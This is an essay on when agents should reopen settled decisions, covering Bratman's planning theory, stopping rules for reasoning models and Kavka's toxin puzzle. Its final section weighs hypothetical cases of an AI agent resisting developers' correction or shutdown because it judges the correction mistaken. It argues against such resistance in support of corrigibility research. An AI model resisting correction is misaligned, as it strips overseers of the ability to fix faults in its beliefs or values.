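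This argument is about tests of a particular alternative. Testing whether the present plan has failed can take little effort and be very reliable. A traveller who learns that her flight is cancelled knows she must reopen her plan, although she still has to choose another flight. It is much harder to know when to reopen a plan that still works, because something better may or may not be available.

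### The filter and the override

In the 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues, options come from two sources. A means-end reasoner looks for gaps in the agent's plans and proposes ways to fill them. If the agent intends to read a certain book today, the reasoner proposes going to the library or the bookstore. An opportunity analyzer proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. For example, Rosie, the repair robot, finds that someone has turned down the contrast on the terminal.

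Every option then goes through two checks in parallel. The compatibility filter compares the option with the agent's existing plans. A compatible option goes on to deliberation, where the agent weighs it against any competitors. The agent ignores a conflicting option unless it meets one of the conditions in the second check, the filter override, which is the reopening trigger in this design. If it does, the agent deliberates between that option and the intention it conflicts with, and may still keep the intention.

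The compatibility filter must also use little computation. One suggestion is to check only whether a new option overlaps in time and place with actions the agent has already planned, which a computer can do quickly. Bratman and colleagues accept that such a filter may be "leaky", letting through some options that conflict with the plans, or "clogged", blocking some that do not.

The override can also cause wasted deliberation or missed opportunities, and making one less common tends to make the other more common. If picture tubes are very expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider replacing a tube whenever she sees another way to fix the terminal. She will then waste some time on tubes too old to be worth repairing. If she comes across a spare tube slightly different from the one she brought, she should probably ignore it, even though it will occasionally be obviously better. The designer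 has to choose conditions that work well on average, so one wasted deliberation or one missed opportunity doesn't show that the override is badly designed.

Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. But the agent knows much more about its fruitless deliberation than its missed opportunities, because it can count the times it reopened a decision and changed nothing but never examines most of the options it ignores. If it adjusts its override using only what it notices, it will tend to become too stubborn. It could correct for this by occasionally picking a blocked option at random, deliberating about it, and recording whether it would have switched.

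### Cariani's test

The 1988 paper doesn't specify which conditions should trigger the override. In Tileworld, Pollack and Ringuette used the difference in points between a new hole and the agent's current target. This takes only one subtraction, but points are not always the right measure. Cariani imagines an agent that wants to reach a certain total as early as possible, and so may do better with a small hole nearby than a large one far away. Cariani rejects the obvious fix of comparing how desirable the two options are overall, because working that out is most of what deliberation does, so the test would take nearly as much work as deliberating.

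Other researchers treat reopening a decision as metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. The agent treats deliberating as one of its possible actions and compares its value with that of carrying on. Cariani's main example is the kind of adaptive agent that Schut and Wooldridge studied, which reconsiders when its target is far away and many new holes have appeared. He objects that choosing these two quantities is arbitrary, since the value of the holes and the distance to the new ones also matter.

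His deeper objection is that this agent runs a simple check on its surroundings and doesn't really reason about its reasoning. If "metareasoning" meant any process that settles whether to deliberate, every trigger for reopening a decision would qualify. The label would then be no help in designing a trigger or deciding whether it should compare expected values, as deliberation does.

Cariani seems right about what the agent does when it runs the check, but the theory of metareasoning can still help whoever designs the check. The designer can use the value of computation to choose among tests that take little computation, trying several triggers in simulation and keeping the one whose reopenings have the greatest net benefit. Bratman similarly thinks that people mostly reconsider, or fail to, out of habit, and that this is rational if the habits have good enough consequences. In both cases,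 the regress ends because the agent doesn't have to evaluate the test every time it is used.

Cariani proposes a test based on what he calls the determinants of desirability, meaning the factors that make an option more or less desirable. In Tileworld, they include a hole's points and its distance. The agent knows some determinants at almost no cost, and it should reopen a decision when a conflicting option is much better on at least one of these:

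*d*ᵢ(alternative) − *d*ᵢ(current) > τᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is an option's score on determinant *i*, and τᵢ is the threshold for that determinant. The agent compares an option only with the intention that answers the same question. For example, it compares a new hole with the hole it is heading for, not with its plan to refuel afterwards.

Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 3 points and its threshold for points is 2. If a 4-point hole appears, the difference is only 1, so the agent carries on without deliberating. If a 7-point hole appears, the difference is 4, so the agent considers how far away the new hole is and where the nearest tiles are before deciding whether to switch. The test works well here because a single subtraction identifies the hole that deserves a full comparison.

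The test can fail when the agent can't see what an option is worth. Cariani describes a version of Tileworld in which the agent learns a hole's value only when it gets close. If it has to be within 5 steps and a 20-point hole appears 8 steps away, the agent knows only that the new hole is farther away than its current target. This doesn't trigger the override, so the agent goes on to collect its 3 points.

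Cariani thinks that unknown determinants should have no effect on the override, because an agent that stopped to investigate them would get bogged down. This is reasonable if most holes are worth about the same. If a few are worth hundreds of points, the agent should sometimes walk over and look, but under this test it never will. Many important decisions are like this. For example, an agent choosing a supplier can quickly compare listed prices and delivery dates, but may need hours of research to learn that a slightly more expensive supplier's parts fail half as often.

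The test can also miss an option that is slightly better in several ways, if no single improvement reaches its threshold. Cariani handles one such case by adding a determinant for the agent's goal of reaching a certain total. But a designer has to foresee each new determinant, and each one creates more false alarms. If ten determinants each independently trigger the override needlessly 2% of the time, the agent will reopen its decision needlessly about 18% of the time. Cariani leaves it to future simulations to compare his test with the alternatives, so nobody yet knows how common either kind of mistake would be.

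### Stopping rules for chains of thought

A similar problem arises when a reasoning model has an answer and could either stop or keep thinking. Researchers have proposed many stopping rules that take little compute, such as stopping when the model's last few answers agree. Jianghong Zhou and colleagues tested such rules on chains of thought they had already recorded from two small models (110 from a 1.5B model and 80 from a 7B model). Checkpoints were 512 tokens apart, and at each one a rule could use only the information available by then. They added 48 tokens to a rule's total for each answer it had to force from the model.

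For comparison, they included an oracle, a rule that uses the correct answer to stop each chain at its best checkpoint. The table shows some of the results.

| Stopping rule | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the full budget | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Drift alarm | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
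| Vote among checkpoint answers | 71.8% | 3,087 | 65.0% | 3,315 |
| Agreement between answers | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

The oracle saved 39% of the tokens but raised the two models' accuracy by only 1.8 and 2.5 percentage points, which is two extra correct chains for each model. No stopping rule could have gained more on these chains at these checkpoints. The gain was small because the models seldom lost a right answer.

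None of the usable rules came close to the oracle. Zhou and colleagues tried 44 versions on the 1.5B model and 21 on the 7B model, including methods from earlier papers, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. On the 1.5B model, the rules that saved tokens lost between 0.9 and 45.5 points of accuracy. Only methods that sampled several chains clearly improved accuracy, and they used three to five times as many tokens. The researchers' own rule, the drift alarm, stops a chain when a trained predictor estimates that the answer has been getting worse. It did no better than stopping every chain at a fixed length that used the same number of tokens.

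At $20 per million tokens, the agreement rule saves about 2.4 cents per question on the 1.5B model but loses 11.8 points of accuracy, so it is worth using only if a right answer is worth at most about 20 cents more than a wrong one. For the drift alarm, the limit is about 13 cents. Tokens from a model this small would normally cost much less than $20 per million, which would lower both limits.

Better rules may exist, because the recorded data didn't allow a fair test of every method. The checkpoints were about ten times farther apart than the reasoning steps that some published rules examine, and two of those rules never stopped a chain at their original settings. Zhou and colleagues also hadn't saved the probabilities the models gave to each token, so they couldn't test rules that stop when the model is confident. Confidence is an obvious signal to try, since the model already calculates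 these probabilities and using them would take almost no extra computation. The samples are also small, and one rule's 0.9-point loss, for example, came from a single chain out of 110.

### Training a model to judge for itself

Developers can also do the compute-heavy part of the judging during training. The model then needs no separate test in use, because training has already changed how much it tends to write.

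De Sabbata and colleagues did this in 2024 with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, which were not reasoning models in the current sense. For each training question, the model wrote four chains of thought. The researchers scored each chain with their version of the value of computation and kept those that scored above the average for their question. They then trained the original model on the chains they kept, and repeated the process for five rounds. The scoring needs the correct answers, but only during training.

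The resulting models wrote less without losing accuracy. To check whether the models had learned to judge difficulty or had just become briefer, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions a model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. Their method widened the gap in length between the two groups, and the 3B model's reasoning chains were up to 50% shorter on the easy questions. Part of that gap may come from the type of question, because the tests combined arithmetic and logic with common sense. A model could learn to write less on all common-sense questions without judging how hard each one is.

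In July 2026, Lee and colleagues tried to train models not to abandon right answers as they keep reasoning. The ordinary reinforcement learning they started from penalises every token in a chain of reasoning that ends wrong, including any part that found the right answer. Their method splits the chain at each answer the model writes along the way. It rewards stretches that lead to a right answer, penalises those that lead to a wrong one, and gives less and less credit for confirming the same right answer.

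When they added this to their strongest baseline, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 58.1% to 59.5%, and the model abandoned its approach 41% less often. But its average chain length stayed within 0.03% of the baseline's. One likely reason is that this version left out the method's explicit penalty for length. Although the paper is called *Know When to Stop*, this model seems to have learned to use its thinking better rather than to stop sooner. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 50.3% to 47.5%, according to the paper's table, although Lee and colleagues claim in their conclusion to have the best accuracy on that set.

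Rewarding brevity directly may discourage useful reconsideration as well as the useless kind. In the same experiments, a bonus for short correct chains lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 61.8% to 58.5%, although the average over all four tests barely changed. Lee and colleagues found that models trained with the bonus were worse at recovering from wrong intermediate answers.

People who use commercial reasoning models already depend on learned judgment of this kind. Even at a fixed effort setting, the model determines how many tokens each question gets. Comparing average scores at different settings shows whether more thinking helps, but not whether the model uses the extra tokens on the questions that need them.

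### Telling a model to think only when necessary

Paglieri and colleagues tried the simpler approach of telling models to plan "only when necessary," but the models tended to plan always or never. The researchers give no figures for these attempts. Their other experiments without training used Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

The failure is understandable because the instruction doesn't include a good test for when to replan. To follow it, the model would have to estimate at each step how much a new plan would improve its results, and it has had no practice at comparing results with and without one. Always planning or never planning is easier. An instruction to replan whenever a monster appears or a needed resource runs out would be closer to the 1988 override and presumably easier to follow.

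After training, the agent decided whether to plan as it wrote the first token of each reply, which began with either a marker that opens a plan or its next action. This easily meets the requirement that the test use much less compute than the deliberation. But the agent learned to do this by training on a single game, and Paglieri and colleagues don't show that the skill carries over to other tasks. Replanning is likely to be most useful in unfamiliar situations, where a learned trigger is also least reliable.

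An agent told to judge each case on its merits may therefore end up reopening every decision or none. A fixed rule can work better than either, as planning every four steps did in Crafter. It will sometimes reopen the wrong decisions, but the agent doesn't have to judge when to apply it.

Fixed rules can also depend on the stakes, which an agent can often learn with almost no extra work. For example, an agent could review every payment above $10,000, or every action it can't undo, before it goes ahead. This would help with the choice of supplier, where Cariani's test fails because the better supplier's advantage is hidden. The size of the contract is enough to justify looking for a better supplier, even if the agent has no sign that one exists.

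## What the costs imply for a highly capable agent

The resource argument for leaving decisions closed has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Thinking uses resources that have other uses.
2. Reopening a decision without new information rarely improves it.
3. An agent has reason not to spend useful resources on something that rarely helps.
4. So a capable agent has reason to leave most of its decisions closed.

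The third premise needs a qualification, because "rarely" leaves out how much the agent gains when reopening does help. A smoke alarm is rarely useful, but most homeowners should buy one. The conclusion therefore holds only for decisions where the expected improvement from reopening is worth less than the resources it uses. That may still include most decisions in a long task, since most are minor, such as which file to open first.

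### Testing the premises

Every thinking token takes computation and time, but the first premise holds only if the agent could use that computation and time for something else. An agent gives up nothing by thinking again if it has a small task, no deadline, and a large compute budget that it can't save for other work.

The second premise is more doubtful. The evidence supports it when a model has already worked out its answer. Much of the recorded thinking came after the answer had settled, and small models seldom lost or gained much by continuing late in a chain of thought. But on hard tasks, agents found more right answers when a prompt told them to try again, even without feedback, though the scoring ignored any that they later abandoned. By a rough estimate, continuing helps one small model until it is about 86% sure of its answer. So the premise is plausible if the agent thought enough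 the first time, but probably false if it decided in a hurry.

An agent can also have good reason to reopen a decision without new information. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, argues that whether to rely on an old decision usually depends on how the conditions for deliberating have changed, which include the available computation as well as the facts. An agent that can't deliberate better now than it did then shouldn't expect to reach a better conclusion. Ferrero is writing about people, but conditions can change much more abruptly for an AI system. If a developer switches to a stronger model halfway through a long project, the new model inherits the weaker one's decisions and might improve many of them using the same facts.

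Some of what an agent loses by thinking further comes from flaws in its reasoning, but even a perfect reasoner would lose something.

| What further thinking can cost | Could better reasoning remove it? |
|---|---|
| Losing a right answer | Yes |
| Switching plans because of errors in the agent's estimates | Yes |
| Thinking on after the answer has settled | Partly, because nobody can always know beforehand that a check will only confirm the answer |
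| Deciding whether to think again | Partly, because a trained habit takes very little compute but still makes mistakes |
| Money and delay | No, although more concise reasoning and better hardware reduce both |
| Other uses of the same compute | No, because this depends on how much compute the agent has and what else it could do with it |

By Good's theorem, an ideal reasoner never expects more thinking to make its decisions worse if the thinking uses no time, compute or other resources. For such an agent, the whole argument against reopening decisions therefore depends on how much of these resources reopening them would use.

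### If thinking becomes nearly free

Reopening a decision may become very cheap. By some estimates, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen at least fivefold a year. An agent that was better at knowing when to stop thinking would spend even less, because it could look at a decision briefly and move on. At $20 per million tokens, an agent that needed only 50 tokens to tell that a decision was still sound could review 1,000 decisions for $1, instead of the $100 it would spend at 5,000 tokens each. An agent that also planned well would not start switching between plans just because it had reviewed them, and a second copy could do the reviewing while the first kept working. Expense, plan-switching and delay would then give such an agent hardly any reason to leave a decision closed.

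A 50-token check takes little compute because it is shallow. An agent can't find out in 50 tokens whether it chose the right approach to a research problem, and on some hard tasks models were still improving after millions of tokens. As agents become more capable, people give them larger tasks, with decisions that take longer to review.

Compute can stay scarce even as its price falls. Suppose the price of 5,000 tokens falls from 10 cents to 1 cent, but the agent can now use them for work worth 50 cents. If its supply of tokens is fixed, using 5,000 of them to reopen a decision means giving up 50 cents' worth of work. An agent that could buy unlimited tokens would give up only the cent it paid for them. Compute therefore stays scarce only while something limits the agent, such as a budget, a deadline or a shortage of chips. All of these limits are common now, and an agent with large enough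 ambitions might always run into one of them.

The two cases mostly concern different decisions. The reason to leave a decision of fixed size and value closed weakens as thinking takes fewer resources. A full review of decisions at the edge of an agent's abilities will probably still take a lot of resources. A highly capable agent might therefore briefly reconsider nearly every decision but review very few in depth. This would still save resources, but the agent would keep far fewer questions closed than Bratman's traveller does.

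### What small models can show

Most of the experiments on lost answers used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and questions with an answer key. They are a poor guide to how often a much more capable agent would lose answers, because developers train models to make fewer such mistakes. The low rate of lost answers in small models is mildly encouraging for larger ones. But that rate comes mostly from mathematics problems, and an agent choosing between two research programmes can't check its choice by recalculating.

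The need for time and compute carries over better to larger models, because they also write their thinking one token at a time, on hardware that somebody could use for something else. The results from small models are thus better evidence of what kinds of cost exist than of how large those costs will be.

The experiments don't directly support either side of the dispute. The view that the reason will fade assumes that prices will keep falling and training will keep improving. Those who think it will stay can point to the gains from very large budgets, but these come mostly from agents trying to solve a problem at all, and bear only indirectly on whether agents should reopen a solution they already have. A better test would let a capable agent finish a plan, give it the option to review the plan, and score what it finally did. The test would also need tasks in which the agent had built other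 plans on the first one.

### Higher stakes

The cost of thinking matters less when more is at stake in the decision. Reopening a decision is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right choice by an amount *g* greater than *C*/*V*, where *C* is again what the agent gives up by thinking and *V* is how much more a right choice is worth than a wrong one. The table shows the break-even value of *g* when *C* is 10 cents.

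| Value of a right choice over a wrong one | Improvement needed to justify reopening |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 10 |
| $100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10 million |

A 10-cent second look at a $1 decision is worth the money only if it raises the chance of getting the decision right by at least ten percentage points, and few will. For a $1 million decision, the agent would have to be almost certain that a second look was useless before 10 cents could be a reason to skip it. The agent would presumably want to think longer about a decision that large, but even 10 million tokens, at $20 per million, would cost $200, and an improvement of 0.02 percentage points would cover that. The resource argument is therefore stronger for routine decisions than for momentous ones.

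This assumes that *C* stays small compared with the stakes, which isn't always true. In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) describes someone defending a ship against an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. He could calculate the attacker's exact position and fire a single missile, but he expects other attacks. So he decides to launch a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes, using extra missiles to save time. Although his life depends on this decision, he has good reason not to reopen it, because doing so would distract him from other attacks that could also kill him.

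### Keeping a policy without exceptions

An agent might leave even a momentous decision closed because its general policy of leaving decisions closed works well overall. Bratman discusses an old objection to this kind of reasoning, which he calls Smart's Problem after the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. Smart was criticizing rule utilitarianism, which justifies moral rules by their consequences and then judges each act by the rules. Suppose you accept a rule of keeping promises because it has good consequences, but you can see that breaking one promise, made to a dying person on a desert island, would have better ones. Smart called keeping the promise anyway "superstitious rule-worship." An agent that leaves decisions closed to save resources would make the same mistake if it left one closed despite seeing that it was well worth reopening.

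Bratman answers by limiting the policy to cases where reopening isn't obviously worthwhile. When it obviously is, the agent must reopen the decision unless it has reason to distrust its own judgment.

A defender of the stricter policy needs that last condition. Suppose an agent believes it has found an exception. Reopening the decision gains $1,000 on average if the agent is right, but if it is wrong, it will abandon a good plan and lose $50,000. Making exceptions is worthwhile only if the agent is right about them more than 98% of the time. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand doesn't change that threshold, so this argument, unlike the one from resources, doesn't weaken as the stakes rise and stops applying only when the agent becomes reliable enough.

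Some evidence suggests that models are bad at judging when to make an exception. Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never. One model gave up right answers when a user merely kept questioning them, although it kept more of them when it could think before replying.

Holton defends a policy of this kind for people facing temptation. According to Ferrero's (2012) review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton thinks that temptation usually works by changing a person's judgment. A smoker who has resolved to quit comes to believe that one cigarette would be fine. If she reconsiders at that moment, she will probably decide to smoke, so she needs the willpower to refuse to reconsider. She can still remind herself of the resolution and her reasons for it, as long as she doesn't treat the question as open.

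On Holton's account, a resolution combines an intention with a second intention not to let temptation overturn the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can overturn the second intention just as easily. Similarly, if a clever but mistaken argument can persuade an AI agent to drop a decision, another such argument might persuade it to drop its policy of not reopening that decision.

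A designer could try to avoid this by building the policy in. Bratman conjectures that the designer of an artificial planner can choose whichever policy works best in the long run, even one without an exception for obvious cases. The designer never has to follow the policy while seeing that it gives the wrong result. But a reasoning model can ask why it should follow a policy in a particular case and write out Smart's objection in its chain of thought. To the extent that it acts on such reflections, it faces the problem that Bratman thought a designer could ignore.

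### The toxin puzzle

An agent can have a reason to form an intention but no reason to carry it out. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that an eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

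Getting the money is harder than it looks. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink the toxin, and the scanner will detect that. The contract forbids arrangements that would make you drink it, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't, and it also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention. You have to form the intention in the ordinary way, knowing that by tomorrow afternoon you will have nothing to gain by drinking.

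Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. He sees them as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, so "one cannot intend whatever one wants to intend". The million dollars offered for intending to drink the toxin gives you a reason to form that intention but no reason to actually drink.

Evidence about the downsides of further thinking doesn't help this agent. Tomorrow afternoon, she won't need to deliberate for long about whether drinking is worthwhile, because she worked that out before midnight. Leaving the question closed and drinking the toxin would save her a moment's thought at most and give her a day of pain. Even if further thinking had serious downsides, she could avoid it by acting on what she already knows and pouring the toxin away.

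Philosophers who think she should drink give other reasons. McClennen's "resolute chooser" drinks because a policy of carrying out such intentions makes it possible to win the million. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, quotes a similar view from David Gauthier, who thinks it rational to carry out a commitment if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking passes this test, because she wins the million and is ill for only a day. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that Gauthier's argument fails, and so does one based on a promise to oneself. Bratman also thinks she shouldn't drink, because by the afternoon it is obvious that she would do better not to.

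Holton leaves the matter more open. He suggests that people may be unable to form the intention, but that this wouldn't show it was irrational, and he asks how we would bring up children in a world with many such offers. Bratman grants that a strategy of resolute choice might suit an artificial planner, though he rejects it for a person who reflects on what she is doing. In each case, the strategy is attractive because it wins the million dollars, not because it saves thought.

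### Carrying out a plan that looks worse

The toxin puzzle shows a limit to the defence of leaving decisions closed. Holton and Bratman defend carrying out a plan that the agent would have dropped if she had reconsidered it, but not one that she has reconsidered and judged worse. The effort of thinking could not justify carrying out a plan already judged worse, because the agent has already done that thinking.

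In another lecture from the course, Holton describes the principle behind Bratman's view, roughly that I shouldn't form an intention that I now believe I should rationally give up when the time comes. A weak version rules out intentions that I believe I should reconsider and revise. A strong version also rules out intentions that I would revise if I reconsidered them, whether or not I ought to reconsider. Holton's counterexample to the strong version is the man defending his ship. He knows that further calculation would lead him to fire one missile instead of a barrage, but he shouldn't do the calculation.

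Holton worries that this may make rationality too fragile, since a person could go from rational to irrational just by thinking about what she was doing. He answers that reconsidering is usually "an involved business". The man on the ship has to stop and calculate the attacker's position, so he can't stumble on it.

Holton's answer may not work for a highly capable agent. If the agent can see almost at once that its plan is slightly worse than another, it may learn this before it can choose not to reconsider. It then has to change the plan or find some other reason to keep it. Holton doesn't discuss such an agent, but his answer suggests that if thinking took little time or compute, the resource argument would be weaker and there would be fewer cases in which an agent could carry out an inferior plan without knowing it was inferior.

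Hinchman (2017) asks why an earlier intention should settle what it is rational to do now if the person would reject it on reconsidering. He answers that when you commit yourself, you expect to be "swept along" later by a narrative understanding of yourself. Whether or not he is right, his answer doesn't depend on how much time or computation reconsidering would take.

### Reasons to persist when thinking is free

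Even an agent that deliberates instantly can have a reason to keep a plan that other people rely on. Suppose an agent schedules deliveries to 200 shops and finds a slightly better schedule every hour. Each change saves $50 in fuel, but each shop uses $1 worth of staff time adjusting to it, so the change costs the shops $200. The agent should usually keep the old schedule. It can still keep looking for better ones, as long as it counts the cost to the shops before switching.

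Promises may support a stronger conclusion. Holton observes that we teach children not to reconsider what to do once they have made a promise or knowingly led someone to rely on them. He suggests that not reconsidering in these cases may be a central moral skill. If so, a person who seriously considers breaking each promise has gone wrong in some way, even if she never breaks one.

Ferrero's argument concerns activities that take time to complete. He starts with idealized agents, frictionless deliberators in Bratman's sense, who deliberate instantly with full information and stable values. Even these agents can't do everything at once. To build a house, such an agent has to lay the foundations before she puts up the walls. Ferrero argues that throughout the work, if she intends to build the house, she rationally ought to believe that, as long as she remains able to, she will continue to approve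 of the project until it is finished. If she expects to lose interest before then, she can satisfy this requirement by giving up the intention now.

So even an agent with unlimited computing power can have a reason to make its activities coherent over time, but that is not a reason to avoid reopening decisions. Ferrero says that frictionless deliberators need not settle anything in advance. They can ask at every moment whether to keep building the house and get the same answer each time, because the reasons for building it haven't changed. His separate constraint on keeping earlier intentions applies only to agents who believe their resources for deliberation are scarce.

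A builder might intend to use brick when stone would be just as good and she hasn't ordered anything yet. Bratman holds that it is irrational by default for her to drop her intention just to adopt the intention to use stone. Ferrero thinks any single switch like this can be perfectly rational. He accepts that an agent who keeps switching between equally good options may waste resources and eventually govern her own life less well, but he thinks this supports only a general policy against repeated switching. If he is right, an agent with unlimited resources would lack one of the main reasons for that policy.

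Bratman's appeal to self-governance is meant to give an agent a reason to keep to its plans in each particular case. Millgram, reviewing Bratman's book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, doubts that most people care about governing themselves as much as this requires. He also points out that a battalion commander acting on orders has to plan consistently too. A commander who fails to do so seems to go wrong in the same way as someone who plans her own life inconsistently, so the explanation should be the same for both. An AI agent working for other people is at least as far from self-governance as the commander.

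### A commitment to accept human correction

Suppose an AI agent has committed to letting its developers stop it, retrain it or change its instructions. AI safety researchers call a system that accepts such changes corrigible. Bratman, Holton and Ferrero did not write about this case, so what follows is an inference from their arguments.

The resource argument works well for everyday corrections. If a user tells the agent to stop renaming her files, the agent should just stop, because it would hardly ever gain anything by using 5,000 tokens to decide whether to obey.

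The argument gives almost no support for the commitment when the agent is convinced that a correction would be a terrible mistake, which is when overseers need the commitment most. If the agent believes that shutting it down would destroy $10 million of work, saving 10 cents on further thinking is no reason to leave the question closed. If it has already concluded that it would do better to resist, it has no further thinking to save, and it is in the same position as the person holding the toxin.

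Developers may release a system only if they believe it intends to accept correction, which gives an agent that wants to be in use a reason to form that intention. As in Kavka's puzzle, the reward comes before the agent has to act on the intention. If Kavka is right, the agent can't form the intention just to get the reward. It also has to see some reason to accept correction when the time comes. The cases differ in that accepting a correction may do a lot of good, whereas drinking the toxin does none. Developers can also use training to change an agent's dispositions directly, which is closer to the hypnosis that the billionaire's contract forbids.

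Overseers could also try to make resistance impossible. Mintoff argues that a person who handcuffs herself to the stove so that she can't answer the door has not formed an intention to leave it unanswered. She might struggle against the handcuffs. Similarly, an agent that can't resist correction need not be committed to accepting it. Overseers may want both the commitment and the restraint, since either could fail.

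A much better reason for the commitment is that the agent's judgment may be wrong. Overseers correct a system because they suspect a fault in its beliefs or values, and the same fault could affect its judgment about when to make an exception. An agent might be sure in 100 cases that it should resist, and be right in 90 of them. If resisting saves $1 million when it is right and costs $100 million when it is wrong, resisting in all 100 cases gains $90 million and loses $1 billion. The agent would do much better never to resist, even though it is usually right.

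These figures are invented, and different ones would give a different answer. The overseers make mistakes too, so the comparison should be between their judgment and the agent's. The argument would weaken if the agent became far more reliable than the overseers, but they would also need a way to know this, because a confidently wrong system may argue as persuasively as a correct one. Until they can tell the two apart, they have reason to want a commitment that doesn't depend on the agent's verdict in each case.

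The agent may share that reason. People can safely give a system more responsibility if they know it will accept correction, just as a friend will go further out of her way for someone who keeps appointments. Once people have relied on the system's commitment to accept correction, Holton's point about promises may apply as well. Neither reason depends on the price of tokens.

The commitment also leaves the agent free to think at length about whether a correction is wise. It could tell its developers that it thinks they are making a mistake and still let them proceed. This uses some tokens, but it might alert them to a real error. The developers need the agent not to resist the correction, whatever it concludes. Refusing to reopen the question would help prevent resistance only if the agent was likely to talk itself into resisting.

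Under Ferrero's constraint, an agent that intends to accept correction for years ought to believe that it will go on approving of doing so. If its only reason for accepting correction is that reconsidering would use too many resources, and it expects thinking to require far fewer resources in the future, it should expect that reason to weaken. It then can't rationally count on its own future approval. It would need a reason that it expected to find convincing even when thinking required almost no resources.
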